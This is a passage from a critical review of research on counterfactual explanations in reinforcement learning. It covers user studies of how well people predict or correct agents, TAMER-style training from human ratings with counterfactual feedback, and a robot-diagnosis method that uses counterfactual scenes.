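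The images showed the kitchen as the agent expected it next to the kitchen as it was, which made the task much like a spot-the-difference puzzle. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of this problem. If a test asks what would have to change for the agent to act differently, a counterfactual explanation will usually contain the answer.

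### Predicting the next move

One way to avoid this problem is to remove the explanation before the test, as Gajcin and Dusparic did when they tested RACCER on the grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon. They kept 121 of 153 participants after attention checks. Each participant learned about two agents, one that walks around walls to save costs and one that chops through them to save time. For each agent, participants studied ten states with counterfactuals and then predicted its action in ten new states without them.

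The 63 people who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the 58 who had seen GANterfactual-RL's. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one more right answer in 20. Every participant saw counterfactuals, so the study cannot show that either kind is better than none. Many of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals on this grid were false, so the gap may be due to false counterfactuals misleading people rather than true ones helping them.

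Participants also said which agent they would use to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. Those who had seen RACCER's explanations chose correctly 53% of the time and the others 59%, which is not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. People who could predict three quarters of the agents' moves had hardly noticed how the agents differed.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their explanations on 81 people, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then showed each group a different explanation. One group read, for example, that going down would lead past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer. After the second round they saw another explanation of the same kind.

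| Explanation | Both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Sentence about the sources of reward on each route | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average Q-value of each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Map of the agent's value estimates | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None, only the agent's actual choice | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between the first group and the last was significant. The sentence stated the colour of the dangerous shapes, which stayed the same in later rounds, so its readers had only one fact to remember. The other participants had to work out the colour from what the agent did.

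Liu and colleagues report that people interpreted an agent's policy correctly 80% of the time with a CAPS diagram and 10% of the time with the next best method, but their detailed results give 70% and 16%. More importantly, the study tested the diagram with its verbal labels, not counterfactuals. The researchers showed 163 online workers a moment from the mountain car task and asked them to find the matching part of the diagram and name the car's next action. With CAPS, 87% named the right action, compared with 47% for the best rival diagram and 3% with no diagram. The last figure is far below chance, probably because few people expect the car to back away from its goal. The rival diagrams had no verbal labels. The CAPS diagram stayed on view and showed the agent's actions, so the study mainly measured whether people could read it.

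Liu and colleagues tested the counterfactuals in a second study, in which students could ask up to three "what if" questions about an agent. The study had no comparison group and mainly measured confidence. Confidence rose for 29% of 51 participants in a grid world and fell for 20%. In the mountain car task, it rose for 48% of 44 participants and fell for 18%. The paper's abstract gives 68.2% for the rise, well above both results. Participants also answered three factual questions about the agent, mostly correctly. They did so before asking any "what if" questions, so their accuracy cannot show what they learned from the counterfactuals.

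### Correcting a crash

To test ACTER, Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 people online and showed each ten crashes on the simulated highway. Half saw a counterfactual sequence for each crash, showing which earlier action to change and what to do instead. The other half saw only which action to change. Everyone then watched further crashes without explanations and had to say which action had been at fault and what the agent should have done. The researchers had picked crashes that only one alternative would have prevented. They dropped one of the ten test questions because of a display error.

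| | Counterfactual sequence | Faulty action only |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Each group had 30 people, who each answered nine questions, so these percentages correspond to 115 and 114 right answers out of 270 for finding the action, and 46 and 50 for correcting the failure.

Both groups had seen the same information about the faulty action, so it is unsurprising that they were equally good at finding it. Only one group had seen what to do instead, so the counterfactual could have made a difference to the second question, but it did not. The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show that explanations are useless. It also does not rule out a small benefit from the counterfactual. Even if every answer were independent of the others, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight percentage points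 in finding the action and six in correcting the failure. RACCER's advantage in prediction was only five points.

Participants nevertheless rated the counterfactuals as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent. Their ratings of satisfaction, completeness, reliability and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The four significant differences are less certain because Gajcin and Dusparic tested eight ratings. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, would require a p-value below about 0.006, and the smallest was 0.0085.

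The researchers attribute the null result to the complexity of the task. Earlier studies had shown people one state and its explanation at a time, whereas theirs required people to connect a sequence of states and actions with the outcome. They suspect that counterfactuals alone may not be enough to explain such behaviour to non-experts, and propose testing experts and combining counterfactuals with other explanations.

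### Helpful, confident and correct

Gajcin and Dusparic worry about the higher confidence because people might rely on an agent they do not understand. They relate it to Celar and Byrne's work, which they read as showing that counterfactuals give people false confidence when predicting a classifier's decisions. Celar and Byrne's finding is narrower. In their first experiment, 177 people studied 16 decisions by an app that judged either whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether a chemical was safe to handle. Some read counterfactual explanations, such as that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations, such as that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. The participants then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases.

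People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful than the other kind of explanation but predicted no better with them. Average accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. People were equally confident after either kind of explanation. The experiment shows that people can overrate how helpful a counterfactual is, but not that counterfactuals inflate confidence. Among these studies, only ACTER's found that people were more confident than a comparison group but no more accurate, and its p-value for confidence was 0.034.

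In a second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's more often if they had read counterfactuals, but only in cases the app judged safe. In unsafe cases, causal explanations worked better. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. A downward counterfactual does this ("he would have been over the limit"), and so does a causal explanation of a bad result ("he was over the limit because"). A simpler possibility is that reading counterfactuals made people more willing to drive or handle the chemical in general. That would also make their decisions match the app's more often in safe cases and less often in unsafe ones.

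If Celar and Byrne's interpretation also holds for agents, it could help explain ACTER's result. ACTER's counterfactuals are all upward, whereas the comparison group saw which action had led to the crash. This is closer to a causal explanation, and causal explanations worked better for bad outcomes in the second experiment.

Satisfaction ratings can also understate how much an explanation helps. In Huber and colleagues' study, people who saw GANterfactual-RL's screens understood the agents better than the control group, which saw no counterfactuals, but were no more satisfied. Those who saw screens from the older method scored somewhat higher on understanding than the control group but were significantly less satisfied (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5). Some participants complained about visual errors in the generated screens.

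### Why the results differ

The next table sets the main results side by side:

| Study | Task | Explanation on view during the task | Comparison | Result with counterfactuals and without, or with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Find the flawed agent | No | Same people, before the explanations | 90% and 57% |
| Huber and colleagues | Name what matters to the agent | Yes | No counterfactuals | 1.65 and 0.80 points |
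| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Predict two choices | No | No explanation | 86% and 55% |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, RACCER | Predict actions | No | Another kind of counterfactual | 76% and 71% |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, ACTER | Correct a crash | No | Faulty action only | 17% and 18.5% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared counterfactuals with. The large gains were all measured against groups that received no explanation or no counterfactual. Where the comparison group received something nearly as informative, the gain was small or absent. Removing the explanation before the test cannot be the only reason for ACTER's result, because three other studies also removed it and people still did better with counterfactuals.

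The studies also differ in whether people could reuse what the explanations taught them. The flawed Space Invaders agent could not see its ship on any screen, and the dangerous shapes on Alabdulkarim and colleagues' grid kept their colour. An agent's policy on the dragon grid was also the same in the test as in the examples. On the highway, however, the way to prevent a crash depends on where the other cars are. Learning that moving to the right lane at the second step would have avoided one crash helps little with the next, when the right lane may be occupied. Ten examples might teach general habits, such as braking earlier, but the test accepted only one solution per crash. This lack of reusable information may matter as much as the length of the chain of events, which Gajcin and Dusparic blame. A study could separate the two by using crashes that all result from the same fault in the agent,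 such as never checking the left lane.

All the clear gains also come from simple games and small grids, so they may not carry over to harder tasks.

### What a trainer needs to know

Correcting an agent requires knowing the task, which is different from knowing the agent's policy well enough to predict what it will do. Someone who has watched the highway agent for an hour may know that it always speeds up behind a slow car, but not whether braking or changing lanes would prevent the crash. An experienced driver may know the right action at once without being able to predict the agent's.

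The kind of understanding a trainer needs depends on the form of feedback. To rate an action, a trainer has to recognize whether it was a mistake. To give action advice, the trainer also has to know a better action, and participants in the ACTER study found one for fewer than one crash in five. A trainer who can predict where the agent tends to go wrong can save feedback for those states, but may still not know what advice to give.

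Knowing what would make the agent act differently is not enough either. The counterfactual about more treacherous ice, for example, helps people predict what the agent will do on other ice. It might also help them change the agent's behaviour by changing its surroundings, which Singh and colleagues propose but did not test. But it does not show whether the detour would be better on the current ice. To judge that, a trainer needs a counterfactual action and its likely result, which is the kind of information ACTER provides.

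A trainer could also see the counterfactual while giving feedback, unlike ACTER's participants during their test. But if the trainer only copied the correction, the system could train on it without asking anyone. A person would add more by choosing between several workable corrections, such as slowing down or changing lanes, based on what passengers prefer. None of these studies tested whether counterfactuals help people make such choices.

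## Counterfactual feedback from trainer to agent

People in the ACTER study rarely found the action that would have prevented a crash. A trainer who does know a better action could tell the agent. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2022) added this option to TAMER, a method in which an agent learns only from a trainer's ratings. People have trained TAMER agents in several studies, but in this paper's experiments the trainer was a program.

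### Predicting the trainer's rating

Knox and Stone (2009) describe TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Knox and Stone assume that the ratings follow a function H(s, a), which gives the trainer's opinion of action a in state s. The agent learns an estimate, Ĥ, and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It ignores the task's rewards, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good.

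After a rating h, the agent corrects its prediction by a part of the error:

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

Suppose that on the grid with ice, the agent predicts a rating of 0.4 for going right and 0.1 for going up. It goes right, and the trainer, who thinks the crossing is too risky, rates this −1. With α at 0.5, the prediction for going right falls to 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1.4) = −0.3, so the agent will go up next time. Knox and Stone found that agents usually needed no other exploration, because a trainer who keeps rating an action as bad eventually lowers its predicted rating below that of another action. The agent doesn't learn from steps the trainer leaves unrated, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

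The formula resembles Q-learning but lacks the term for future value. A Q-learning agent has to work out which of its past actions led to a reward at the end. In TAMER, the trainer has already considered an action's consequences when rating it, so the agent can learn Ĥ by ordinary supervised learning.

The remaining difficulty is that people take time to react. In one version of the mountain car task, the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate a single action. Knox and Stone assumed that a rating refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier and spread the credit evenly over those 0.4 seconds. An action that falls entirely within that period gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

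Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on the mountain car task. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while one of the better self-taught agents needed 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but had learned nothing after 100 games. For the first five episodes of the mountain car task, the human-trained agents beat a self-taught agent tuned for long-run performance. After that, the two were about equal. So human ratings helped early in training, and an extension of TAMER has to improve on a method that already learns quickly.

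### The version for images

Knox and Stone used a linear model, which can't learn much from a screen full of pixels. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network. They first trained an encoder, without any human input, to compress the two latest screens of the Atari game Bowling from 51,200 numbers to 100. Two small layers of 16 units each then turn these 100 numbers into predicted ratings, with one output for every action. The network learns by minimizing

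w [ Ĥ(s, a) − h ]²

where the weight w is the probability that the trainer meant the rating for that particular step. Warnell and colleagues spread it evenly over the period from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the rating, because trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell. At 20 screens per second, one rating applies to about 76 steps and each gets 1.3% of the weight. The agent also stores all ratings in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them between key presses.

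Nine people trained an agent for 15 minutes each, after ten minutes of practice, and gave about 1,000 ratings in that time. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own after 7 minutes, and six of the nine trained an agent that played better than they did. Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same screens, and their agents learned nothing useful. This is good evidence that people can train an agent with ratings on a task they can judge better than they can perform, though it comes from a single game.

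### Adding a second example

Karalus and Lindner published their extension in 2021 as *Accelerating the Convergence of Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Explanations* and revised it in 2022. The trainer still rates what the agent did, but can also add a triple (s′, a′, h′) of a state, an action and the rating that pair would have earned. A counterfactual action keeps the original state (s′ = s), and a counterfactual state keeps the original action (a′ = a).

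The training loop has four steps:

1. The agent observes the state and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.
2. The trainer rates the action.
3. The trainer may add a counterfactual, and the agent learns from the rating alone if there is none.
4. The agent updates Ĥ with whatever it has received and returns to the first step.

The loss that the network minimizes has three parts. Leaving out the weights, it has the form

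L = [ Ĥ(s, a) − h ]² + [ Ĥ(s′, a′) − h′ ]² + C

The first part is the error on the actual rating, and the second is the error on the counterfactual one. The third, C, is a contrast term that pushes apart the network's embeddings of the two cases, which are its internal lists of numbers representing them. This term is meant to keep the embeddings of a bad case and its good counterpart different, even when the two look similar on the screen.

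A small example shows what each part contributes to an update. Suppose the embedding of a state is a single number that also serves as the predicted rating for going right. It is 0.3 for the square next to the ice and 0.5 for the same square with dry floor ahead. The trainer rates going right as −1 and adds that it would have earned +1 on a dry floor. For the contrast term, take a common formula, C = max(0, 1 − d)², where d is the distance between the two embeddings. The loss is then

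1.3² + 0.5² + 0.8² = 1.69 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 2.58

One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes the predictions as follows:

| Parts of the loss in use | Going right, ice ahead | Going right, dry floor ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Rating only | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Rating and counterfactual | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| All three | −0.12 | 0.76 |

With all three parts, the loss falls to 0.85, and the agent already predicts a bad rating for the crossing and a good one for the dry floor. The counterfactual would probably matter more in a real network than it does in the table, because the predictions for the two squares would share weights. A bad rating for the ice would therefore also lower the prediction for the dry floor, and the counterfactual would counteract this.

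### When the contrast term does nothing

The contrast term can only separate embeddings that already differ. In the network of Warnell and colleagues, the hidden layers process only the state, and the action only determines which output to read. "Going right from here" and "going up from here" therefore have the same embedding, and the distance between them is 0 whatever the weights are. With the formula above, C would always be 1 and its gradient always 0, so the agent would learn nothing from it.

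If Karalus and Lindner's learner uses one embedding per state in this way, counterfactual actions affect learning only through the second part of the loss, as additional ratings for actions the agent did not take. The contrast term could help only if the network took both the state and the action as input, so that each state-action pair had its own embedding.

For counterfactual states, the contrast term does have an effect, but not always a desirable one. All actions share the embedding of a state. Ice ahead matters for going right but not for going left, so a network that pushes the embeddings of the two squares apart for one action also disturbs its predictions for the others. The ratings already push the two predictions for going right apart, towards −1 and +1. An experiment with and without the contrast term would show whether it is worth including.

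### The performance difference lemma

Karalus and Lindner also give a theoretical argument, based on a result that goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, and to Kakade's thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003). The performance difference lemma compares two policies, here an expert E and a learner L. It uses the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would normally do:

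A_L(s, a) = Q_L(s, a) − V_L(s)

Here Q_L is the value of taking action a and then following the learner's policy, and V_L is the value of following it from the start. The lemma is

V_E(s₀) − V_L(s₀) = average of Σ γᵗ A_L(sₜ, aₜ)

where the states sₜ and actions aₜ come from the expert's behaviour. The proof is short. On average, each advantage equals the reward plus the discounted V_L of the next state, minus the V_L of the current one. When these are added up, every V_L cancels except the first, which leaves the expert's total reward minus V_L(s₀).

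Karalus and Lindner argue that counterfactuals speed up learning because they supply the expert's choices, which make up the sum on the right. But the lemma requires the expert's actions in states the expert visits, and a counterfactual gives the expert's action in a state the learner visited.

In the grid with ice, suppose the expert crosses the ice, which is worth 7.1 points, while the learner takes the detour, worth 6.6, and would turn back if it ever found itself on the ice. Going right from the start then has an advantage of about −2.3 for the learner, because it would take the penalty for the ice and still walk the detour. The entire benefit comes one step later, on the ice, where continuing right has an advantage of about 3.1, or 2.8 after discounting. The sum of −2.3 and 2.8 is the difference of about 0.5 between the two policies. But the learner never steps on the ice, so a trainer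 who responds to what the learner does has no chance to correct it there.

The argument can be repaired by exchanging the two policies in the lemma:

V_E(s₀) − V_L(s₀) = − average of Σ γᵗ A_E(sₜ, aₜ)

The states and actions are now the learner's, and the advantages are the expert's. In the example, the learner goes up from the start, which has an advantage of −0.5 under the expert's values. Its later steps are what the expert would do from there, so they have an advantage of 0. The whole gap therefore comes from one decision in a state the learner visits, and the feedback "right would have been better than up" corrects that decision.

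Even in this form, the lemma does not show that counterfactual feedback is faster than ratings. A plain "bad" for going up also refers to a negative A_E in a state the learner visits, so the lemma implies that both kinds of feedback are useful in the same states. The lemma also does not guarantee that every correction helps. If the learner accepts the correction and goes right, but still turns back once it is on the ice, it will step on and off the ice forever. Its value falls from 6.6 to about −5.3 and stays there until the trainer also corrects the second decision.

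The lemma offers less support for counterfactual states, such as a dry floor in place of the ice, because they may be states that neither policy ever reaches. Kakade and Langford argue for training on states the learner seldom visits, because a method that concentrates on its usual states can miss improvements elsewhere that it needs for near-optimal performance. They therefore let the agent start from a broad range of states. Karalus and Lindner's trainer instead chooses a state because the action just taken would have been right there, but the learner may not need that state.

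The lemma also differs from TAMER in that an expert's advantage measures how large a mistake is, while a rating of good or bad shows only that there was one. People's standards may also change during training. Knox and Stone expected trainers to demand more as the agent improves, and according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later research showed that human feedback depends on the agent's current policy. The replay buffer might therefore hold an early rating of "good" for an action that the same trainer would rate "bad" an hour later.

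### An expert program as trainer

Karalus and Lindner's experiments use a simulated trainer based on an expert agent. The trainer can rate the learner's action by comparing it with the action the expert would choose. If the two differ, the expert's action serves as the counterfactual action. A counterfactual state is harder to produce, because the trainer has to find a state in which the expert would do what the learner has just done. This feedback is the only information the learner has about the expert.

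Simulating the trainer lets the researchers run the same training many times and control how often and how well the trainer responds. But it removes most of the problems that the human studies faced. A simulated trainer can respond to every step, so nobody has to guess which of 76 steps a rating refers to, and it applies the same standard from the first episode to the last.

Researchers can make the program less reliable by adding random errors, but people's errors are not random. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) concerns a bias towards positive feedback among people who train robots. Unlike random errors, this bias does not cancel out as ratings accumulate. A trainer who rates a mediocre action as good sees nothing to correct, so the agent will not receive a better alternative.

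### Results of the two versions

The first version reports large gains early in training. In LunarLander, the agent must land a spacecraft gently, and a score of 200 conventionally counts as success. Minigrid is a set of small grid worlds where the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1 and falls with every step.

| Task | Ratings only | With counterfactual actions | With counterfactual states |
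|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, episode 10 | −295 | −108 | 41 |
| Minigrid, episode 25 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Both kinds of counterfactual worked better than ratings alone in both tasks. Counterfactual states did best in LunarLander, where they improved the outcome from a crash to a mediocre landing, and counterfactual actions did best in Minigrid. These figures come from agents that were still learning, so they indicate something about learning speed but not how good the agents eventually became. They also do not show how much work a trainer would save, which would require comparing the number of ratings each agent needs to reach the same score.

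The method was not robust in every environment, and in MountainCar training failed when half of the feedback was random. If a random rating is equally likely to be right or wrong, three quarters of all the ratings are still correct. An agent could average out the errors if it received many ratings for the same action, but this method is meant to train agents with very few. Counterfactuals may make the problem worse, because a trainer who wrongly rates a good action as bad and then offers an alternative gives the agent two false examples instead of one.

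In the revised version, counterfactual actions outperform counterfactual states. This reverses the first version's most impressive result, the 41 points in LunarLander, so there is no good basis for claiming that states are better feedback. The result for actions is more consistent, and it is also more useful because people can name an action much more easily than a state.

The revised version also tests sparse, poor, downward and random feedback. Sparse feedback is the most realistic, because Warnell and colleagues' trainers pressed a key only about once every 25 steps. Poor feedback is relevant because few trainers are experts. But neither condition includes the delays and biases of a real person's feedback.

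A trainer giving a downward counterfactual as feedback would say "going up was good, and going right would have been bad". This may help less, because if "good" means that the agent found the best action, the trainer has already implied that all the others are worse. The extra example can still keep the network from overestimating the value of an action the agent has not tried, but it doesn't direct the agent to a new action.

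### Counting the information

An agent that receives more information should learn faster, whether or not that information is an explanation. Suppose exactly one of four actions is right, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the agent has just tried one of them. A "bad" then gives the agent log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, and a "bad" that comes with the right action gives it log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A "good" also gives 2 bits, but the agent gets one only a quarter of the time. On average, a rating alone gives 0.81 bits, and a rating with a counterfactual action gives 2 bits.

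An agent that remembers every rating and chooses among four actions makes an average of 1.5 mistakes in each state before it finds the right action by trial and error. If the trainer names the right action after the first mistake, the average falls to 0.75. With seven actions, the averages are 3 and 0.86. Any trainer who says what to do should therefore produce a large gain over plain ratings, and the gain should grow with the number of actions.

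TAMER does not use all of this information. The second part of the loss treats "up would have been good" as one more rating. The agent does not infer that up is better than left or down, so it may try those next if it predicts higher ratings for them than for up.

It is less clear how much information a counterfactual state gives the agent. A state in LunarLander consists of eight numbers, including position, speed and angle, so describing one takes far more bits than naming one of four actions. But most of those bits are irrelevant to landing. The agent learns from a single label, good or bad, for a well-chosen example. It will learn more from a state that differs from the original only in the feature that matters than from one that differs in every respect.

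Every rating with a counterfactual also gives the agent two labelled examples instead of one. To control for this, Karalus and Lindner use an agent that receives random samples in place of counterfactuals. But this agent's loss also lacks the contrast term. If the agent with counterfactuals learns faster, this may be because the trainer chose good examples or because of the contrast term. Comparing the two agents without that term would distinguish between these explanations.

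Random samples have another drawback as a control, because they may come from states that have little to do with the agent's current mistakes. A stricter test would have the trainer rate a randomly chosen alternative action in the same state. Both agents would then get two labels for each mistake and would differ only in whether the trainer had picked the better action. Action advice would also be a useful comparison, since "go up" identifies the right action just as "going right was bad, going up would have been good" does.

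### What a person would have to do

These experiments had no human participants, and Karalus and Lindner did not measure how much time or effort a trainer needs to give a counterfactual. When the counterfactual is an action, it might take little of either. If an agent has four actions, for example, the trainer could press one of four keys instead of a key for "bad", which might take hardly any longer if the trainer knows which action the agent should have taken. But as Knox and Stone point out, a trainer can sometimes tell that the agent did badly without knowing exactly why.

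Counterfactual feedback is harder when the agent acts quickly. Nobody can choose an alternative to each action of a car that acts every 150 milliseconds, and it's unclear how an agent should use an alternative that arrives late. Spreading a late "bad" over the last 76 steps of a bowling game does limited damage. But if the agent spread "up would have been good" over the same steps, it would learn that up was right at every step, when in Bowling the timing of that move decides where the ball goes. To prevent this, the trainer would have to pause the game and point to the right step, which takes time they could have spent giving more ratings.

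Warnell and colleagues' trainers gave about one rating every 0.9 seconds, or about 1,000 in 15 minutes. If a counterfactual took two seconds longer, a trainer could give about 310 in that time, so each would have to be worth more than three ratings for the agent to learn more. By the count above, a counterfactual action is worth about two and a half average ratings when there are four actions and the trainer is always right. Counterfactuals might still help if the trainer saved them for mistakes, where the ratio is closer to five.

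A counterfactual state is even harder to provide. On the grid, a person could click on the ice to remove it, but in LunarLander the trainer would have to specify a position, a speed and an angle at which firing the left engine would have been right. Karalus (2024) acknowledges a similar problem in *Tell me why*, a later paper in which trainers annotate their preferences with explanations. Robots often combine several sensors whose readings are hard for people to understand, and Karalus writes that asking for explanations at that level of detail would drastically increase the mental load.

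In the same paper, Karalus answers the two main objections to this line of research. The first is that richer feedback takes more thought. Karalus replies that the agent learns faster from it, so the trainer needs to give less feedback in total. Karalus adds that people may find it less frustrating than a binary choice, and accepts that the balance depends on the task, the interface and the trainer. This is reasonable, but it remains a guess that the trainer's total effort is lower until someone measures the time and effort each piece of feedback takes.

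The second answer defends the simulated trainer, which Karalus used again in 2024 and calls a weakness of the evaluation. A program lets researchers run many more trials and vary one factor at a time. Karalus considers this more useful to them than a study with a handful of people, which could not show the gains with statistical confidence. That is a fair point about small studies, but more runs make the estimate for the simulated trainer more precise without bringing it closer to the result for a person who hesitates, responds late or names the wrong action.

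Larger studies with real trainers are also feasible. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. They note that most earlier studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers themselves, or used a trained program instead of people. Each of the 50 trained agents for ten minutes per task, moving a mouse over a scale from bad to good to give the agent a continuous rating at every step.

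On a maze task and a game of hide-and-seek, agents trained this way succeeded up to 40 percentage points more often than agents trained with an improved version of Deep TAMER. Zhang and colleagues' agents also learned from the task's rewards, so the improvement may not be due to the interface alone. Still, the result suggests there are easier ways to get more information from a trainer than asking for counterfactuals. A trainer can indicate on a scale how bad an action was without knowing a better one.

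The 15 trainers with the best scores on tests of reaction time, spatial reasoning and similar skills produced better agents than the group as a whole. Naming a better action probably takes more skill than rating one, so counterfactual feedback could widen this gap, which an experiment with one ideal trainer cannot detect. *CREW* (2024) describes another experiment in which 50 people trained agents with Deep TAMER, so such a test has been feasible for some time with the method that Karalus and Lindner extended. No study of their counterfactual feedback with human trainers seems to have been published.

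## Counterfactuals shown to the trainer

In Karalus and Lindner's experiments, the trainer supplied counterfactuals for the agent to learn from. A system can also generate a counterfactual from the agent's policy and show it to the trainer. This improves training only if the trainer understands the counterfactual and gives different feedback because of it, and the agent learns more from that feedback. Few studies test all of these steps, and Gajcin and Dusparic found that counterfactuals did not help non-experts correct an agent's crashes. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) give the trainer an easier task in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*. The trainer shows a robot the right behaviour once, and the counterfactual helps determine which features of the scene the robot should ignore.

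### A robot that has never seen a glass mug

The method is for a robot that learned its task in a factory and fails in a customer's home. The robot's policy is trained by imitation learning, which is supervised learning on demonstrations. But the method only needs to run the policy, so it should also work on one trained by reinforcement learning.

In Peng and colleagues' example, the robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. Its owner asks for a glass one, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner can see the crash but not whether the cause is the glass, the table or the position of the mug. The procedure has five steps:

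1. The robot attempts the task, and the user says whether it failed.
2. After a failure, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. The system edits the scene, runs the policy in each edited version and looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the user did.
4. The system shows the user the failed run and the successful one, and asks whether the edited feature should matter for the task.
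5. If it should not matter, the system makes copies of the demonstration in which only that feature varies, and retrains the robot on the original and the copies.

The third step solves

argmin Σ [ Φ(s)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s*)ᵢⱼ ], subject to |a*ₜ − hₜ| < ε at every step t

Here s is the scene in which the robot failed and s* is the edited scene. Φ turns an image into a list of features, where j is a feature of object i, such as its material. The bracket is 1 where the two scenes differ, so the sum counts the edits. The user's action at step t is hₜ, the robot's action in the edited scene is a*ₜ, and ε is the difference the system tolerates. This formula has the same structure as the classifier formula, except that the desired output is a whole sequence of actions.

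Suppose the system can change the material of the mug, its colour and whether the coffee table is there:

| Edit | Number of changes | What the robot does | Matches the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red glass instead of clear glass | 1 | Makes the same wrong movement | No |
| No coffee table | 1 | Makes the same wrong movement but hits nothing | No |
| Ceramic mug | 1 | Fetches the mug as the user did | Yes |
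| Ceramic mug and no coffee table | 2 | Fetches the mug as the user did | Yes |

The search returns the ceramic mug. Removing the table would also have prevented the crash, but the formula compares actions, not outcomes. Comparing actions can also make the search reject a good explanation, for example if the robot would fetch a ceramic mug by going left around the table and the user went right. Peng and colleagues mention that a measure of distance between whole trajectories could replace theirs.

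The counterfactual state shows what caused the robot to fail, but only the user knows whether that feature should affect the robot's behavior. Most users would say that a mug's material is irrelevant. The system then edits every image in the demonstration to show the mug in other materials, keeps the user's actions and retrains the policy. A user who wanted a mug and regards the glass object as a cup would say that the material does matter. The system then trains on the single demonstration, without edited copies.

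The copies should save the user work. "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs", Peng says in MIT AeroAstro's *A faster way to teach a robot*. In the study's most varied task, an object can have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. If neither matters, one demonstration gives 2,349 versions. These versions are correct only if the same movements work for every object, so the method suits differences in colour better than differences in weight.

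The method also has to run the robot in scenes that don't exist, which in practice requires a simulator or a very good image editor. It searches by brute force. With four objects of this kind, there are 432 ways to change one shape or colour and about 79,000 ways to change two. Peng and colleagues gave their search advance information about the order in which to examine the objects, which they acknowledge may not be practical.

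### What people could diagnose

In a pilot study without counterfactuals, five people each had to say which features mattered in five tasks where a robot arm puts one object on another. None did better than chance. Two listed too many features because they didn't know which ones would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For instance, if the task was to put an object on "the blue pan", they chose the target's colour but not its shape, because they did not imagine that the target could be anything but a pan. This suggests that people need help judging which features matter, a judgement the method leaves to them. Answering a yes-or-no question about one feature is much easier than listing all the features that matter.

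In the main study, 20 participants each completed 12 tasks at MIT, giving 240 responses. The tasks came from three simulated domains: moving to a coloured goal, unlocking a door with a key to reach a goal, and the robot arm. In eight tasks, an object's appearance had changed or a new object had been added. In the other four, the cause was something outside the list of editable features, such as the location of the goal. Participants watched the robot fail and named the feature they thought had caused the failure, or answered "none". They also said whether the feature should matter for the goal the researchers had given them. Then they saw a counterfactual run and answered again.

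People identified the cause significantly more often with counterfactuals in all three domains (p < .001). The difference was largest for the robot arm, which had by far the most features to choose from. Peng and colleagues report the accuracies only in a chart.

The p-value makes the result look more impressive than it is because, as in the coffee-making study, the counterfactual contains the answer. For example, the robot fails with a yellow goal and succeeds in the same scene with a red one. In the four tasks with other causes, the search found no valid counterfactual, so people who understood the method could still infer that the right answer was "none". In real use, the system would not need the user to make this diagnosis, since it has a record of which feature it edited.

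The design also makes the comparison hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues call it "between-subject", which normally means that different people saw different conditions, and they refer to a baseline group and an experimental group. But they describe each person answering both before and after seeing the counterfactual. The 240 responses could be single answers from 20 people with 12 tasks each, or pairs of answers counted as one. If people did answer twice, some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt at the same failure. The chi-squared test also assumes independent answers, but twelve answers by one person are not independent, and two answers to the same task are even less so. A control group that watched the failed run twice would show how much of the improvement comes from the second attempt.

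The more useful result is that people could usually tell when a feature mattered to the goal. For example, the goal might be "go to the blue object" when the counterfactual showed the robot going to a red one. People correctly said that such changes were not acceptable 79% of the time, which is 63 of 80 answers if half of the eight relevant tasks were of this type. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would have learned to ignore a difference that mattered. People's answers differed significantly from those for tasks where the feature was irrelevant (p < .001), so they weren't just approving whatever the system proposed.

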